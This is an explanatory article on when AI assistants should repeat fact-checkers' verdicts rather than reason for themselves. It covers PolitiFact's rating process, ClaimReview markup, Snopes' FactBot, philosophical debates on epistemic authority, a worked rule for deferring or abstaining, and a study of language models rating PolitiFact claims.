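# When AI assistants should defer to curated verdicts instead of reasoning for themselves

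## What does it mean for an assistant to defer to a curated verdict?

Fact-checking organizations research claims by politicians, pundits and social media users, and publish a conclusion about each one. People now also ask AI assistants, the chatbots and search tools that run on large language models, whether such claims are true. An assistant with access to the fact-checkers' work can repeat their conclusion or work out its own answer. Collections of medical, legal and government guidance raise the same choice, though researchers have measured it best for fact-checks.

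Suppose a user asks whether Oregon is the most trade-dependent state in the United States. John Kitzhaber, then its governor, said so in a campaign debate on July 18, 2014. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site whose working rules Adair (2013) set out in *Principles of PolitiFact*, rated this False. One assistant replies only that PolitiFact rated the claim False in 2014 and links the article. Another reads the article, looks up newer trade figures, and reports whether they still support the rating. A third doesn't use PolitiFact, but chooses a measure of trade dependence and ranks all fifty states by it. All three could be competent and still disagree, because exports alone may give a different ranking from exports plus imports, and figures from 2014 may not match this year's.

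PolitiFact's collection is a *curated archive*, a fixed set of verdicts or guidance that people have researched, edited and published. A *verdict* is the archive's published conclusion about one claim, here the "False" next to Kitzhaber's sentence. *Deference* means giving that verdict as the answer in place of the assistant's *fresh judgment*, the conclusion it would have reached itself, which may come from its training, from reasoning or from an open web search.

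The assistant that weighs the rating against newer figures is a mixed case. It may rely heavily on PolitiFact, but it would answer "true" if the figures were strong enough, so it is still making a fresh judgment with the verdict as one piece of evidence. Whether an assistant defers or judges matters when it disagrees with the archive, since otherwise a user may see no difference apart from the citation. The distinction is also less clear when a model repeats a conclusion it absorbed from PolitiFact's article in training, without mentioning PolitiFact, or when a web search returns the article as its top result. Neither is strictly deference, because the assistant can still conclude otherwise, but the user may read much the same answer.

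### How fact-checkers make a verdict

An assistant that defers relies on somebody else's procedure. According to Adair, a PolitiFact writer researches a claim, using on-the-record interviews, and drafts an article with a list of sources and a recommended rating. After the article is edited, a panel of at least three editors decides the rating. During the 2012 Republican convention, a reporter for the Columbia Journalism Review watched Adair and two colleagues debate a statement by Nikki Haley, then governor of South Carolina, about a federal labor case against Boeing. The writer had proposed Half True, and the editors checked whether the research in his article supported that rating. In an earlier guide to the scale, Adair noted that reviewers had occasionally changed a rating.

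Other fact-checkers work less uniformly. Snopes, which checks subjects ranging from doctored photographs to the text of bills in Congress, says no single method covers all its work. Usually one staff member does the initial research and writes the first draft. That person tries to contact the source of the claim and relevant experts, and searches news reports, journals, books and statistics.

PolitiFact's scale has six ratings:

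| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant left out |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but missing important details or out of context |
| Mostly False | Some truth in it, but it ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well |

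The menu on PolitiFact's *Artificial intelligence* page still listed these six labels in 2026, but the labels and their definitions have changed slightly over the years. The earlier guide used "Barely True" instead of "Mostly False". It also defined Half True as an accurate statement with important omissions, while the later definition calls the statement only partially accurate. Software that treats every Half True rating as equivalent does not account for this change in definition.

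A rating also depends on rules that a one-word answer leaves out. When a statement contains several factual assertions, PolitiFact examines each one but gives a single rating to the whole statement, so a user who asks about one assertion may get a rating that covers them all. PolitiFact also places the burden of proof on the speaker, so a low rating could reflect either a politician's failure to produce evidence or evidence that the politician was wrong.

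PolitiFact bases its ratings on when the speaker made the statement and what information was available then. Barack Obama once said that the Chicago White Sox could still mathematically reach the playoffs, and PolitiFact rated the remark True in September 2009. That verdict is still correct about the remark, but it doesn't help someone who asks about the White Sox today.

### How software reads a verdict

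Fact-checkers make their articles easier for programs to use by adding labeled fields to the code of their pages, using a shared markup called ClaimReview. Poynter (2025), the journalism institute that houses the International Fact-Checking Network, traces the idea to a small group in 2015 that included Glenn Kessler of *The Washington Post*. ClaimReview is part of Schema.org, a family of web standards that also lets search engines recognize recipes and film listings.

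Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, a guide for website owners, works through an invented fact-check of the claim that the world is flat:

| Field | What it holds | In Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | A short summary of the claim, preferably under 75 characters | "The world is flat" |
| itemReviewed | Who made the claim, when, and where it appeared | The "Square World Society," June 20, 2024, with a link to an opinion article |
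| author | The publisher of the fact-check | "Example.com science watch" |
| reviewRating | The rating in words and, optionally, as a number on a stated scale | "False"; 1 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| url | The address of the full fact-check | A link to the article |

Google requires the summary, the rating and the link, and recommends the rest. It also requires the site to have a corrections policy or a way for readers to report errors, to use traceable sources, and to have no ties to a campaign, party or elected official.

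The markup leaves out the evidence behind the verdict, so a program has to follow the link to get it. The example has a date for the claim but none for the fact-check, so an assistant that read only these fields could not tell how old the verdict was. Ratings are also hard to compare between organizations. According to Google's guide, rating schemes can differ in subtle ways, especially in the middle of the scale, and search results display only the wording, never the number. A program that converted every organization's ratings into scores from 1 to 5 and compared them would be treating the scores as equivalent, though fact-checkers never agreed on a common scale.

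Still, Poynter put the total number of tagged fact-checks at more than 250,000 by July 2025. Between 1,000 and 10,000 web domains use the *claimReviewed* field, according to an August 2026 Google count given in Schema.org's entry for it.

### Google's 2025 change and what followed

For ten years the main use of ClaimReview markup was in Google's search results. A person who searched for a dubious claim could see the claim, the conclusion and the fact-checker's name without opening the fact-check. Google (2025) announced on June 12 that it would phase out this display and six others, saying that people did not commonly use them and that they no longer added significant value. The change would not affect page rankings or uses of the markup outside Google Search.

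Fact-checkers objected to the change. *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, cited Google's own 2019 figure of more than 11 million appearances a day and European Union reporting of over 120 million views in six months of 2024. A Google spokesperson told Poynter that the change was a minor cleanup that affected a very small percentage of results and did not change traffic to the pages. Both can be right, since 11 million appearances a day is a large audience for fact-checkers and a small share of Google's results. But traffic is a poor measure of what searchers lost, because people who read the conclusion in the search result learned it without clicking.

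Google continued to maintain Fact Check Explorer, its search engine for fact-checks, according to a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. In August 2026, Google's *Fact Check Tools API* still let other programs query the same results. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University, which created ClaimReview with Google and fact-checkers, also publishes a free dataset. By mid-2024 the dataset held more than 240,000 claims, each with the statement, the speaker, a date and the rating. The supply of new verdicts has held up fairly well despite a loss of funding. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects on June 1, 2026, down from 441 at the end of 2025.

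So a developer who wants an assistant to consult fact-checkers' verdicts can get them. Some fact-checkers already use ClaimReview to provide cues to chatbots, Poynter reported, and Kessler hoped that language models would give the tags a new use. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this won't happen simply because the tags exist. *Google Shows How Structured Data Reaches AI Mode Answers* (Southern, 2026) describes a slide that Google presented about AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Markup in JSON-LD, the format of the ClaimReview example above, first goes into Google's index of entities, and AI Mode does not read the raw markup when a user asks a question. The slide covered structured data in general, so we can't tell from it how much of a fact-checker's rating reaches the answer.

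Publishing a fact-check isn't enough to make an assistant defer to it either. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and multiple models responded with misinformation both before and after it had written about them. The models may not have found the fact-checks, or may have found them but not given them enough weight. Either way, a general-purpose assistant does not defer to an archive of fact-checks unless someone builds it to do so.

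### Assistants that answer from an archive

Snopes did so in 2024 with FactBot, a chatbot that answers questions from the Snopes archive. Cal Poly DxHub, a technology center at California Polytechnic State University, built the prototype with Amazon's cloud-computing division and described its parts in *Snopes.com integrates a generative AI FactBot to improve user interactions*. The team first used a model to turn the text of each Snopes article into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the system turns it into an embedding too and searches the archive for the articles with the closest embeddings. A language model, originally Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a short answer from those articles. TechRadar's *This AI bot will check for you if Bigfoot is real* noted that the answer links to the articles behind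 it.

This design is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. In a RAG system, a search step fetches documents that look relevant, and the program gives them to the model along with the question. The documents might be verdicts from an archive or any pages on the open web, and the developer might instruct the model to stick to them or to treat them as evidence, so RAG doesn't always involve deference. FactBot defers because its developers confined it to one archive and told it not to go beyond it.

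When the archive has nothing suitable, FactBot tells the user that it doesn't have enough information to respond. This is *abstention*, which means declining to give a verdict and saying so. It differs from answering "false," and a user who asks about a rumor that Snopes never checked should not conclude that Snopes debunked it. The system also logs the questions it could not answer, and Snopes' staff review the log for topics to cover next.

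FactBot's model puts a Snopes article into its own words and can garble it, and an outdated article will produce an outdated answer. The similarity search can also return an article about a similar but different claim. This is a problem of claim matching, the step of finding the stored verdict that fits the question. TechRadar was therefore too generous when it wrote that FactBot avoids both hallucinations (a model's confident inventions) and obsolete answers by keeping to Snopes' databases. Cal Poly said more cautiously that FactBot minimizes the risk of hallucination.

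The same design works for archives that contain no ratings. *The Washington Post* built Climate Answers, which answers climate questions from the newspaper's own climate journalism. Deferring here means repeating what the paper's reporters found. This takes more interpretation than repeating a label such as "False", because the assistant has to extract a conclusion from an article that may not state one in a single word.

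Fact-checkers have also pooled their work. RoundCheck, a Nigerian fact-checking outlet, reported that sixty signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network had partnered with a European network and several regional alliances to launch a Global Fact-Check Chatbot. One aim is to spread corrections of debunked claims across languages.

NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, has a chatbot that defers to those journalists about which publishers to read. The chatbot, NewsGuard AI, draws on about 12,000 sources that they have rated as generally reliable, and cites the publishers it uses in each response. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*, reported its expansion to France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom. People have vetted the publishers, but no one has necessarily ruled on the particular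 claim a user asks about. If two reliable newspapers disagree, or if neither addresses the claim directly, the chatbot has to judge for itself whether the claim is true.

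## When is deferring better than judging for oneself, in principle?

Snopes' FactBot repeats what Snopes' writers concluded, even where the language model inside it would have answered differently. Philosophers have long argued about whether people should defer to experts in this way. Suppose a patient has a doctor who is right more often than she is. On the *preemption view* of expert authority, she should set her own reasons aside and believe the doctor. On the *total evidence view*, she should treat the doctor's opinion as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows. FactBot's design follows the preemption view, while an assistant that reads PolitiFact's rating of the Oregon trade claim and then checks it against newer figures follows the total evidence view.

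### The argument from track records

The preemption view began in political philosophy. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. Linda Zagzebski extended his answer from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On her account, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons and "is not simply added to them". If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite too. The person still has her other reasons but doesn't rely on them. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is in a hurry and that tickets are expensive, but she doesn't base her decision on either fact.

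Raz's main argument concerns track records, and Jennifer Lackey quotes it in full in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) before attacking it. Raz imagines that he knows an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does, and that he compromises by giving its answer some extra weight. He then makes mistakes at the authority's rate when the extra weight leads him to its answer, but at his own higher rate when he still keeps his own. He can match the authority's rate only by following it every time.

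Suppose an archive has the correct verdict on 90% of 1,000 true-or-false claims, an assistant judges 75% of them correctly, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. These figures and the others in the worked examples below are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Archive right** | 675 claims | 225 claims |
| **Archive wrong** | 75 claims | 25 claims |

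An assistant that always repeats the archive's verdict gets 900 claims right. If it keeps its own answer in a random third of the 300 disagreements, it gets 850 right. Zagzebski cites laboratory studies with the same pattern. When a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, rats learn to pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials, which works out to being right 62.5% of the time.

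Lackey answers that this shows at most that one should always follow the authority, not that the authority's reason has to replace one's own. Someone who gave the authority enough weight to win every time would have the same record. She also denies that always following the authority is the best policy. It would be better to follow it except when one knows it is wrong, or except when its claim is highly doubtful. In the example, suppose the assistant has newer official statistics on 40 of the disputed claims and is right about 35 of them. If it overrides the archive only on those 40, its total rises from 900 to 930.

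Raz assumed that no other relevant information was available, so the 930 doesn't refute his claim under that assumption. But an assistant with web access often has other information, so the track record argument applies to it only if it can't tell which disagreements it is likely to be right about.

An assistant may be unable to identify mistaken verdicts by how absurd they look. Thomas Grundmann points out in *Preemptive Authority* that true expert judgments often strike laypeople as obviously false. One of his examples is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet about 85% of people stay put. Grundmann adds that incompetent people tend not to notice their incompetence, so they are quick to find a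 correct opposing view ridiculous. An assistant that dismissed every verdict it found implausible would presumably lose some of the archive's most useful ones, the surprising claims that turned out to be true.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Grundmann thinks there is a better argument for preemption than track records. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that, according to Einstein, it is not simply true or false that two events happen at the same time. This conflicts with her everyday experience. But Einstein almost certainly took such experience into account. If Sara adds it to his opinion as further evidence, she counts it twice and ends up at least slightly away from the conclusion of someone who had all her evidence and weighed it better. So she can't use her own reasons, just as she couldn't use a widget's red appearance as evidence of its color once someone trustworthy had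 told her that a red light was shining on it.

The argument requires that Sara have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the same evidence could support several equally rational answers. Grundmann expects these three conditions to hold in most encounters between laypeople and experts, but they fail more often for fact-checks. The fact-checker lacked any evidence that appeared after publication, and two panels of careful editors might reasonably choose different ratings for a claim that falls between Half True and Mostly False.

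Sara can only presume that Einstein considered her evidence, but an assistant can usually check which evidence a fact-check considered, because the article links or lists its sources. If PolitiFact's article on Oregon cites a table of state exports for 2013, an assistant that finds the same table has learned nothing new and shouldn't count it against the rating. If it finds figures for 2025, it can use them even under the preemption view.

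Lackey's most serious objection concerns authorities who are badly wrong. She describes a churchgoer who trusts her pastor on moral questions and is told by him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her own reasons on the subject, she can't use any of them to reject it. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous statement can defeat the belief that the speaker is an authority. A patient whose doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life could stop treating the doctor as an authority on her health. Lackey finds this hard to distinguish from weighing the evidence, and Grundmann, though he defends preemption, agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. Once a person's own reasons have no weight, they can't overturn her judgment that the speaker is an authority.

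His own solution is to let the patient use reasons from outside medicine. She would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them, so she can infer that most other doctors disagree with hers. He admits that this wouldn't work in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinion, where it could be rational to accept the prescription. This uncomfortable result applies to some real assistants. A chatbot allowed to use only one archive is in much the same position as the isolated patient, because nothing it is allowed to consult would expose a bad verdict.

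A defender of the total evidence view can accept the warning about double counting, because counting evidence twice is a mistake in weighing it. The disagreement with Grundmann is about whether rereading the same evidence can add anything. Suppose an assistant works through the table PolitiFact used and gets a different ranking. It has no new evidence, but its second reading could catch an error. Grundmann treats the expert's judgment as the rational response to the evidence, which leaves a second reading with nothing to add. But if experts sometimes make errors, an independent second reading is worth something, even from a less reliable reader.

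In practice, both camps allow similar exceptions. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends the total evidence view for the reverse situation, people deferring to AI systems, but still makes deference the default. A user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. All four exceptions also apply to an assistant consulting an archive. Lange also argues that preemption is especially risky with AI because many systems give a conclusion without reasons. This is less of a worry with a published fact-check, provided the assistant reads the article and not only the rating.

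### Better information or better reasoning?

An authority can deserve deference for its information or for its judgment. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2006) defers to his local weather forecaster on both grounds. She has all of his information and more, and he trusts the way she forms opinions from it, so when she puts the chance of rain at 60%, he does too. If she were drunk, he would no longer trust her judgment. If he had been secretly seeding the clouds, he would have information that she lacked, and her forecast of a 5% chance of rain would be too low. He should then believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding.

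Elga states this precisely. Let P be a person's own probabilities, P′ the advisor's, and H some claim, such as that it will rain. The person treats the advisor as an *expert* if

P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H),

meaning that on learning the advisor's probability he adopts it. He treats her as a *guru* if

P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is the extra information that he has and she doesn't. He adopts the probability she would give after taking X into account.

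Ned Hall draws a closely related distinction in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). A *database expert* deserves deference because she has more information, and an *analyst expert* because she is better at working out what the information supports.

When a fact-check first appears, its writers arguably have better information than an assistant, because of their reporting, and better analysis, because editors reviewed the rating. Neither advantage is permanent. The article's information is fixed at publication unless someone updates it, while an assistant that can search the web can keep finding more. The analytic advantage depends on the model, and a strong current one may interpret a table of trade statistics as well as an editor does. The most lasting advantage is probably the information that fact-checkers gathered themselves, because even a model that reasons better than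 the editors can't use what a source told the reporter unless the article included it.

Other archives combine records and analysis in different proportions. A collection of statutes is nearly all records, and an assistant that reasons brilliantly about what a law should be can still be wrong about its actual text. The panel behind a medical guideline works largely from published trials, which an assistant may also be able to read, so the case for deferring to the panel rests more on its analysis.

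An archive's information is older than the assistant's, so Elga's guru seems the right model for it. On this model, the assistant should defer to what PolitiFact's editors would have concluded about Oregon if they had seen this year's figures. Because it can't ask them, it has to use its own judgment to apply their standards to evidence they never saw. Deferring to an old verdict in this way therefore involves some fresh judgment. It may still be better than judging the claim from scratch, because the assistant keeps the editors' reading of the claim and their choice of what to measure.

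### A rule for choosing between them

In an earlier paper, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey argued that as a general policy people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace them. An assistant can choose claim by claim, and four probabilities are enough for a simple rule:

- *m* is the chance that the stored verdict addresses the claim the user asked about.
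- *v* is the chance that such a verdict is correct today.
- *w* is the chance that a false match, a verdict on some other claim, happens to give the right answer anyway.
- *s* is the chance that the assistant's fresh judgment is correct.

Deferring can give the right answer in two ways. The verdict may address the claim and be correct, which has probability *mv*. Or it may address a different claim and be right by luck, which has probability (1 − *m*)*w*. So the assistant should defer if

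*mv* + (1 − *m*)*w* > *s*.

Suppose *v* = 0.95, *w* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.75. If the assistant is 90% sure of the match, deferring is right with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895, which is above 0.75, so it should defer. If it is only 60% sure, the probability falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.73, so it should judge for itself, even though the archive is just as accurate as before.

The break-even point is *m* = (*s* − *w*)/(*v* − *w*), which here is about 0.64. It rises as assistants get better. With *s* = 0.9, the assistant would have to be about 91% sure of the match for deferring to be the better choice, and if *s* were higher than *v*, deferring would be worse even with a perfect match. The same can happen when a verdict is old. If *v* falls to 0.7, even a perfectly matched verdict is right less often than an assistant with *s* = 0.75.

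All four numbers should describe the kind of claim at hand. An assistant might be right 95% of the time about arithmetic and 55% of the time about a rumor that started yesterday, and an average over both would understate its accuracy on arithmetic and overstate it on the rumor. Developers can estimate *m* and *v* by having people check a sample of matches and verdicts. If most of the rumors that users ask about are false, and most of the verdicts in the archive are "False", the luck term *w* will be high, because a verdict on the wrong rumor will usually still give the right label. The assistant would then look accurate even when it cites an article about a different rumor.

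### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

The rule picks the better of two answers, but the better one may still not be good enough to give. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *c*, and abstaining is worth 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 0.8, and if it does nine times as much, the threshold is 0.9. A question about the dose of a medicine needs a much higher threshold than one about a celebrity's height.

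The assistant should therefore compare deferring with judging, take the better, and give that answer only if it clears the threshold. The table applies this to four cases, with *w* = 0.4 throughout and *c* = 4:

| Case | *m* | *v* | *s* | Chance of being right if it defers | What to do when *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good match | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.895 | Defer |
| Doubtful match | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.73 | Abstain, since 0.75 is below 0.8 |
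| Aging verdict | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.67 | Abstain, since 0.75 is below 0.8 |
| Stronger assistant | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.895 | Judge for itself |

When it is doubtful that an archived fact-check matches the user's claim, the assistant's own judgment is better than the archive's verdict, but the assistant should give neither. Setting the value of abstaining at exactly zero is a simplification. Abstaining could be harmful, because a user who hears only "I don't know" may go and ask a less careful source. It can also help the user if the assistant links to the related fact-check and notes that it may concern a different claim.

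### When the archive and the assistant agree

The rule chooses between the archive's answer and the assistant's, but on the total evidence view the two can also be combined. Suppose again that the archive is right 90% of the time and the assistant 75% of the time, with independent errors, and that the claim is as likely to be true as false before either answers. The archive's verdict alone then has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and the assistant's has odds of 3 to 1. If they agree, the odds multiply to 27 to 1, so their shared answer has a probability of 0.964. If they disagree, the odds are 9 to 3 in favor of the archive's answer, a probability of 0.75. An assistant that lets the archive's verdict preempt its own judgment stays at 0.9 in both cases.

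The table of 1,000 claims gives the same result. The assistant and the archive agree on 700 claims and are right about 675 of them, or 96%. They disagree on the other 300, and the archive is right about 225 of those, or 75%. Preemption's 0.9 is correct as an average over all 1,000 claims, but it is too low for the claims where they agree and too high for those where they disagree.

Under both views, the assistant still gives the archive's verdict every time, so a user who saw only "true" or "false" couldn't tell them apart. They differ once the assistant can abstain. With *c* = 4 and a threshold of 0.8, an assistant that is 0.9 confident in every verdict answers everything. It gets 900 right and 100 wrong, for a score of 900 − 400 = 500. The assistant that combines the two answers abstains on all 300 disagreements, gets 675 right and 25 wrong, and scores 675 − 100 = 575. It scores higher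 because it uses its own judgment to decide when to abstain, even though it never prefers that judgment to the archive's.

Critics of preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, have made related points. Christoph Jäger argued in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption gives especially troubling results when a person already agrees with the authority, because her own good reasons then add no support to her belief. Christian Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, set out to show formally that preemption is false under reasonable assumptions about reliability.

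The assistant's judgment can also outweigh the archive's if the assistant is confident enough about a particular claim. Suppose it has recalculated a figure and is 97% sure of the result, and that it is right 97% of the time when it is that sure. Its odds of being right are about 32 to 1, compared with the archive's 9 to 1, so when the two disagree, the chance that the assistant is right is about 0.78. On the total evidence view it should side with itself, though at *c* = 4 it should say nothing. On Grundmann's view the answer depends on whether the calculation uses anything the fact-checkers hadn't already considered. This all depends heavily on the assistant's confidence being accurate. If it is right only 80% of the time when it says 97%, its true odds are 4 to 1, and the archive is more likely to be right.

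Conflicts between archives are also a problem for preemption. Lackey objects that if two authorities disagree, choosing the better supported one means weighing them, which preemption forbids. Using odds avoids this problem, because two equally reliable archives that contradict each other cancel out, leaving the assistant with its own 75%.

### When the assistant learned from the archive

The figure of 0.964 holds only if the assistant and the archive make mistakes independently. Often they won't, because models can absorb fact-checks in training. When a model agrees with PolitiFact, it may have reached the same conclusion separately, or it may be repeating a verdict from PolitiFact's article in its training data. In the second case, the assistant is counting one verdict twice, the error Grundmann warned Sara against.

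As an extreme case, suppose a model does no fact-checking of its own. It recalls the archive's verdict correctly 81.25% of the time and reports the opposite the rest of the time, whether or not the verdict was right. Since the archive is right 90% of the time, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.8125 × 0.9 + 0.1875 × 0.1 = 0.75, the same accuracy as the independent assistant. But whether the model agrees with the archive depends only on whether it remembered the verdict correctly. The chance that the archive is right is therefore 0.9 in either case, so the preemptive assistant's estimate is correct.

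So a developer can't tell from an accuracy score whether a model's second opinion is useful. Real models probably fall between the independent judge and the faulty copy, closer to the copy on famous hoaxes and closer to the independent judge on obscure statistics. A fairer test would turn off web search and use claims that fact-checkers first examined after the model's training ended. Even then, the model's errors may not be independent of the fact-checkers' errors, because both could have relied on the same mistaken report.

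Adding more opinions helps only if they are independent. Grundmann describes an expert at mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If all the laypeople work separately and get the same result, their agreement outweighs the expert's answer. If each is right 51% of the time, 55 of them agreeing would be enough. But if they all copied one person, their agreement would be no more reliable than that person's answer. A thousand answers sampled from one model are much closer to copied answers than to independent ones. Likewise, if five fact-checking sites rate a claim False and four of them cite the fifth, an assistant should treat their ratings as closer to one verdict than to five.

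## How much does a curated archive improve accuracy?

The probabilities in those examples were illustrative, but DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured something close to the real ones in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. The study appeared in the findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They asked fifteen language models to rate more than 6,000 political claims, with and without PolitiFact's archive, and the archive raised the models' scores by 233% on average. The models could read PolitiFact's rating before giving their own, so the increase is weaker evidence than it seems that their ratings came closer to the truth.

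### How the PolitiFact experiment worked

The team collected PolitiFact's fact-checks from the site's launch in 2007 through October 2024. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to summarize each article in one paragraph, and put the 24,451 usable summaries in a searchable database. Two people compared 100 summaries with the original articles. One judged all 100 faithful, and the other found minor inaccuracies in three.

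The fifteen models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and dated from 2024 and early 2025. Some reason at length before answering, and some can search the web. Each model received a claim, the name of whoever made it, and definitions of PolitiFact's six ratings. It had to choose a rating or answer "Not enough information".

One Facebook claim in the archive is that all McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland. For a claim like this, the program put the words "Facebook posts claimed" before the claim and searched the database for the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning to that text. It added those summaries to the prompt and told the model to rely on the most relevant ones. Each summary ended with the official rating, which for this claim was "PolitiFact verdict: False".

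DeVerna and colleagues scored the answers by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, *precision* (P) is the share of the claims the model gave that rating where PolitiFact agreed, and *recall* (R) is the share of the claims PolitiFact gave that rating where the model agreed. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average F1 across the six ratings. With the archive, GPT-4o Search had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.64 on Pants on Fire, which gives an F1 of 0.78. Its F1 on the other five ratings was between 0.91 and 0.97, and its macro F1 was 0.92.

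That was the best score in the experiment. The table shows a selection of the models, with six summaries in the archive condition:

| Model | Extra ability | Macro F1 without the archive | Macro F1 with the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
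| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | Web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but not Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse when it could search, and it gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers.

The archive helped every model, but not equally. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest, scored only 0.38 even though the right rating was nearly always in its prompt. GPT-4o mini did better with the archive alone than its search version did with both the archive and the web. The web pages may have made the search version less likely to use a correct answer it already had from the archive, but the two are separate models, so the comparison isn't clean.

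Many of the remaining mistakes are trivial. Based on the precision and recall that DeVerna and colleagues report for each rating, about 60% of the claims that GPT-4o Search misrated with the archive were Pants on Fire claims, and it probably called most of these False. The two ratings differ only in whether the claim is also ridiculous, so a user who was told that a Pants on Fire claim was False would hardly be misled.

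### Why the gain is so large

The 233% is an average of 35 relative gains, one for each combination of model and number of summaries. A relative gain is large when the starting score is low. Llama 3.2 11B rose from 0.15 to 0.66, a gain of 351%, while GPT-4o Search rose from 0.76 to 0.92, a gain of 21%. GPT-4o Search could have gained at most 32%, which would have required a perfect score.

Most of the starting scores were very low. With this mix of ratings, choosing one of the six at random would score about 0.16, so the two smaller Llama models did slightly worse than chance. GPT-4o without help matched PolitiFact's rating on 27% of the claims, less than the 31% that a program would have matched by always answering "False".

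GPT-4o could have scored this low and still known a fair amount about the claims. A model may know that a statement is misleading and still choose Mostly False where PolitiFact's editors chose Half True. It also loses credit whenever it abstains. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test by Hoes and colleagues in which the much weaker GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it had to choose only between true and false. For a user who just wants to know whether to believe a rumor, that test is more relevant than the six-way one.

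Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, in *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, described the result as a 233% improvement in accuracy. General readers would probably think this means the models became more than three times as good at telling truth from falsehood, but nobody measured that.

### Reproducing a verdict and finding the truth

The search step put the right summary among the top three for 96% of the claims and among the top six for 98%. Given the right summary, a program without a language model could have scored perfectly by copying the label at the end. So the scores of around 0.9 show that a model can find a label in a few paragraphs of text and repeat it. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the key limitation of language models is "not how models reason over information" but whether they have the right information. Their experiment can't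 show that reasoning isn't the key limitation, because the information they supplied included the answer.

They also defined the right answer as PolitiFact's rating, so a model got credit for repeating any mistake PolitiFact made and lost credit for getting that claim right. GPT-4o Search with the archive agreed with PolitiFact on 92% of the claims. If PolitiFact is right about 90% of the claims, that score is consistent with the model being right about anywhere from 82% to 98% of them. The low figure assumes that the model disagreed only on claims PolitiFact got right, and the high figure assumes that it disagreed only where PolitiFact was wrong and was right each time.

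Two further choices made the archive look better than it would in use. Every test claim was in the database, but many claims that users ask about are in no archive. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact on 27% of claims by itself and on 86% when given six summaries. If a fifth of users' claims were in the archive, and the model did as well on the rest as it did by itself, the overall figure would be 39%. The search queries also used the archive's own wording of each claim and the speaker's name, whereas a user who half remembers a post about french fries and Bill Gates would type something much vaguer.

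In the rule for choosing between deferring and judging, the experiment fixed *v*, the chance that the verdict is correct, at 1, and *m*, the chance that it fits the claim, at about 0.98. An assistant's own judgment would therefore have to match PolitiFact more than 98% of the time to beat deference, so the experiment was very unlikely to favor fresh judgment, however good the models were.

It does tell us something useful about web search. All the PolitiFact articles were on the open web, but GPT-4o Search linked to the matching one in only 46% of its answers when it had no archive. A developer who wants an assistant to repeat PolitiFact's verdicts would therefore do much better to supply them directly. The same figure makes the 0.76 for GPT-4o Search hard to interpret. The model was often reading PolitiFact's own article, so its score mixes fresh judgment with something close to deference.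 (Its citations also leaned to the political left.)

### Evidence without the verdict

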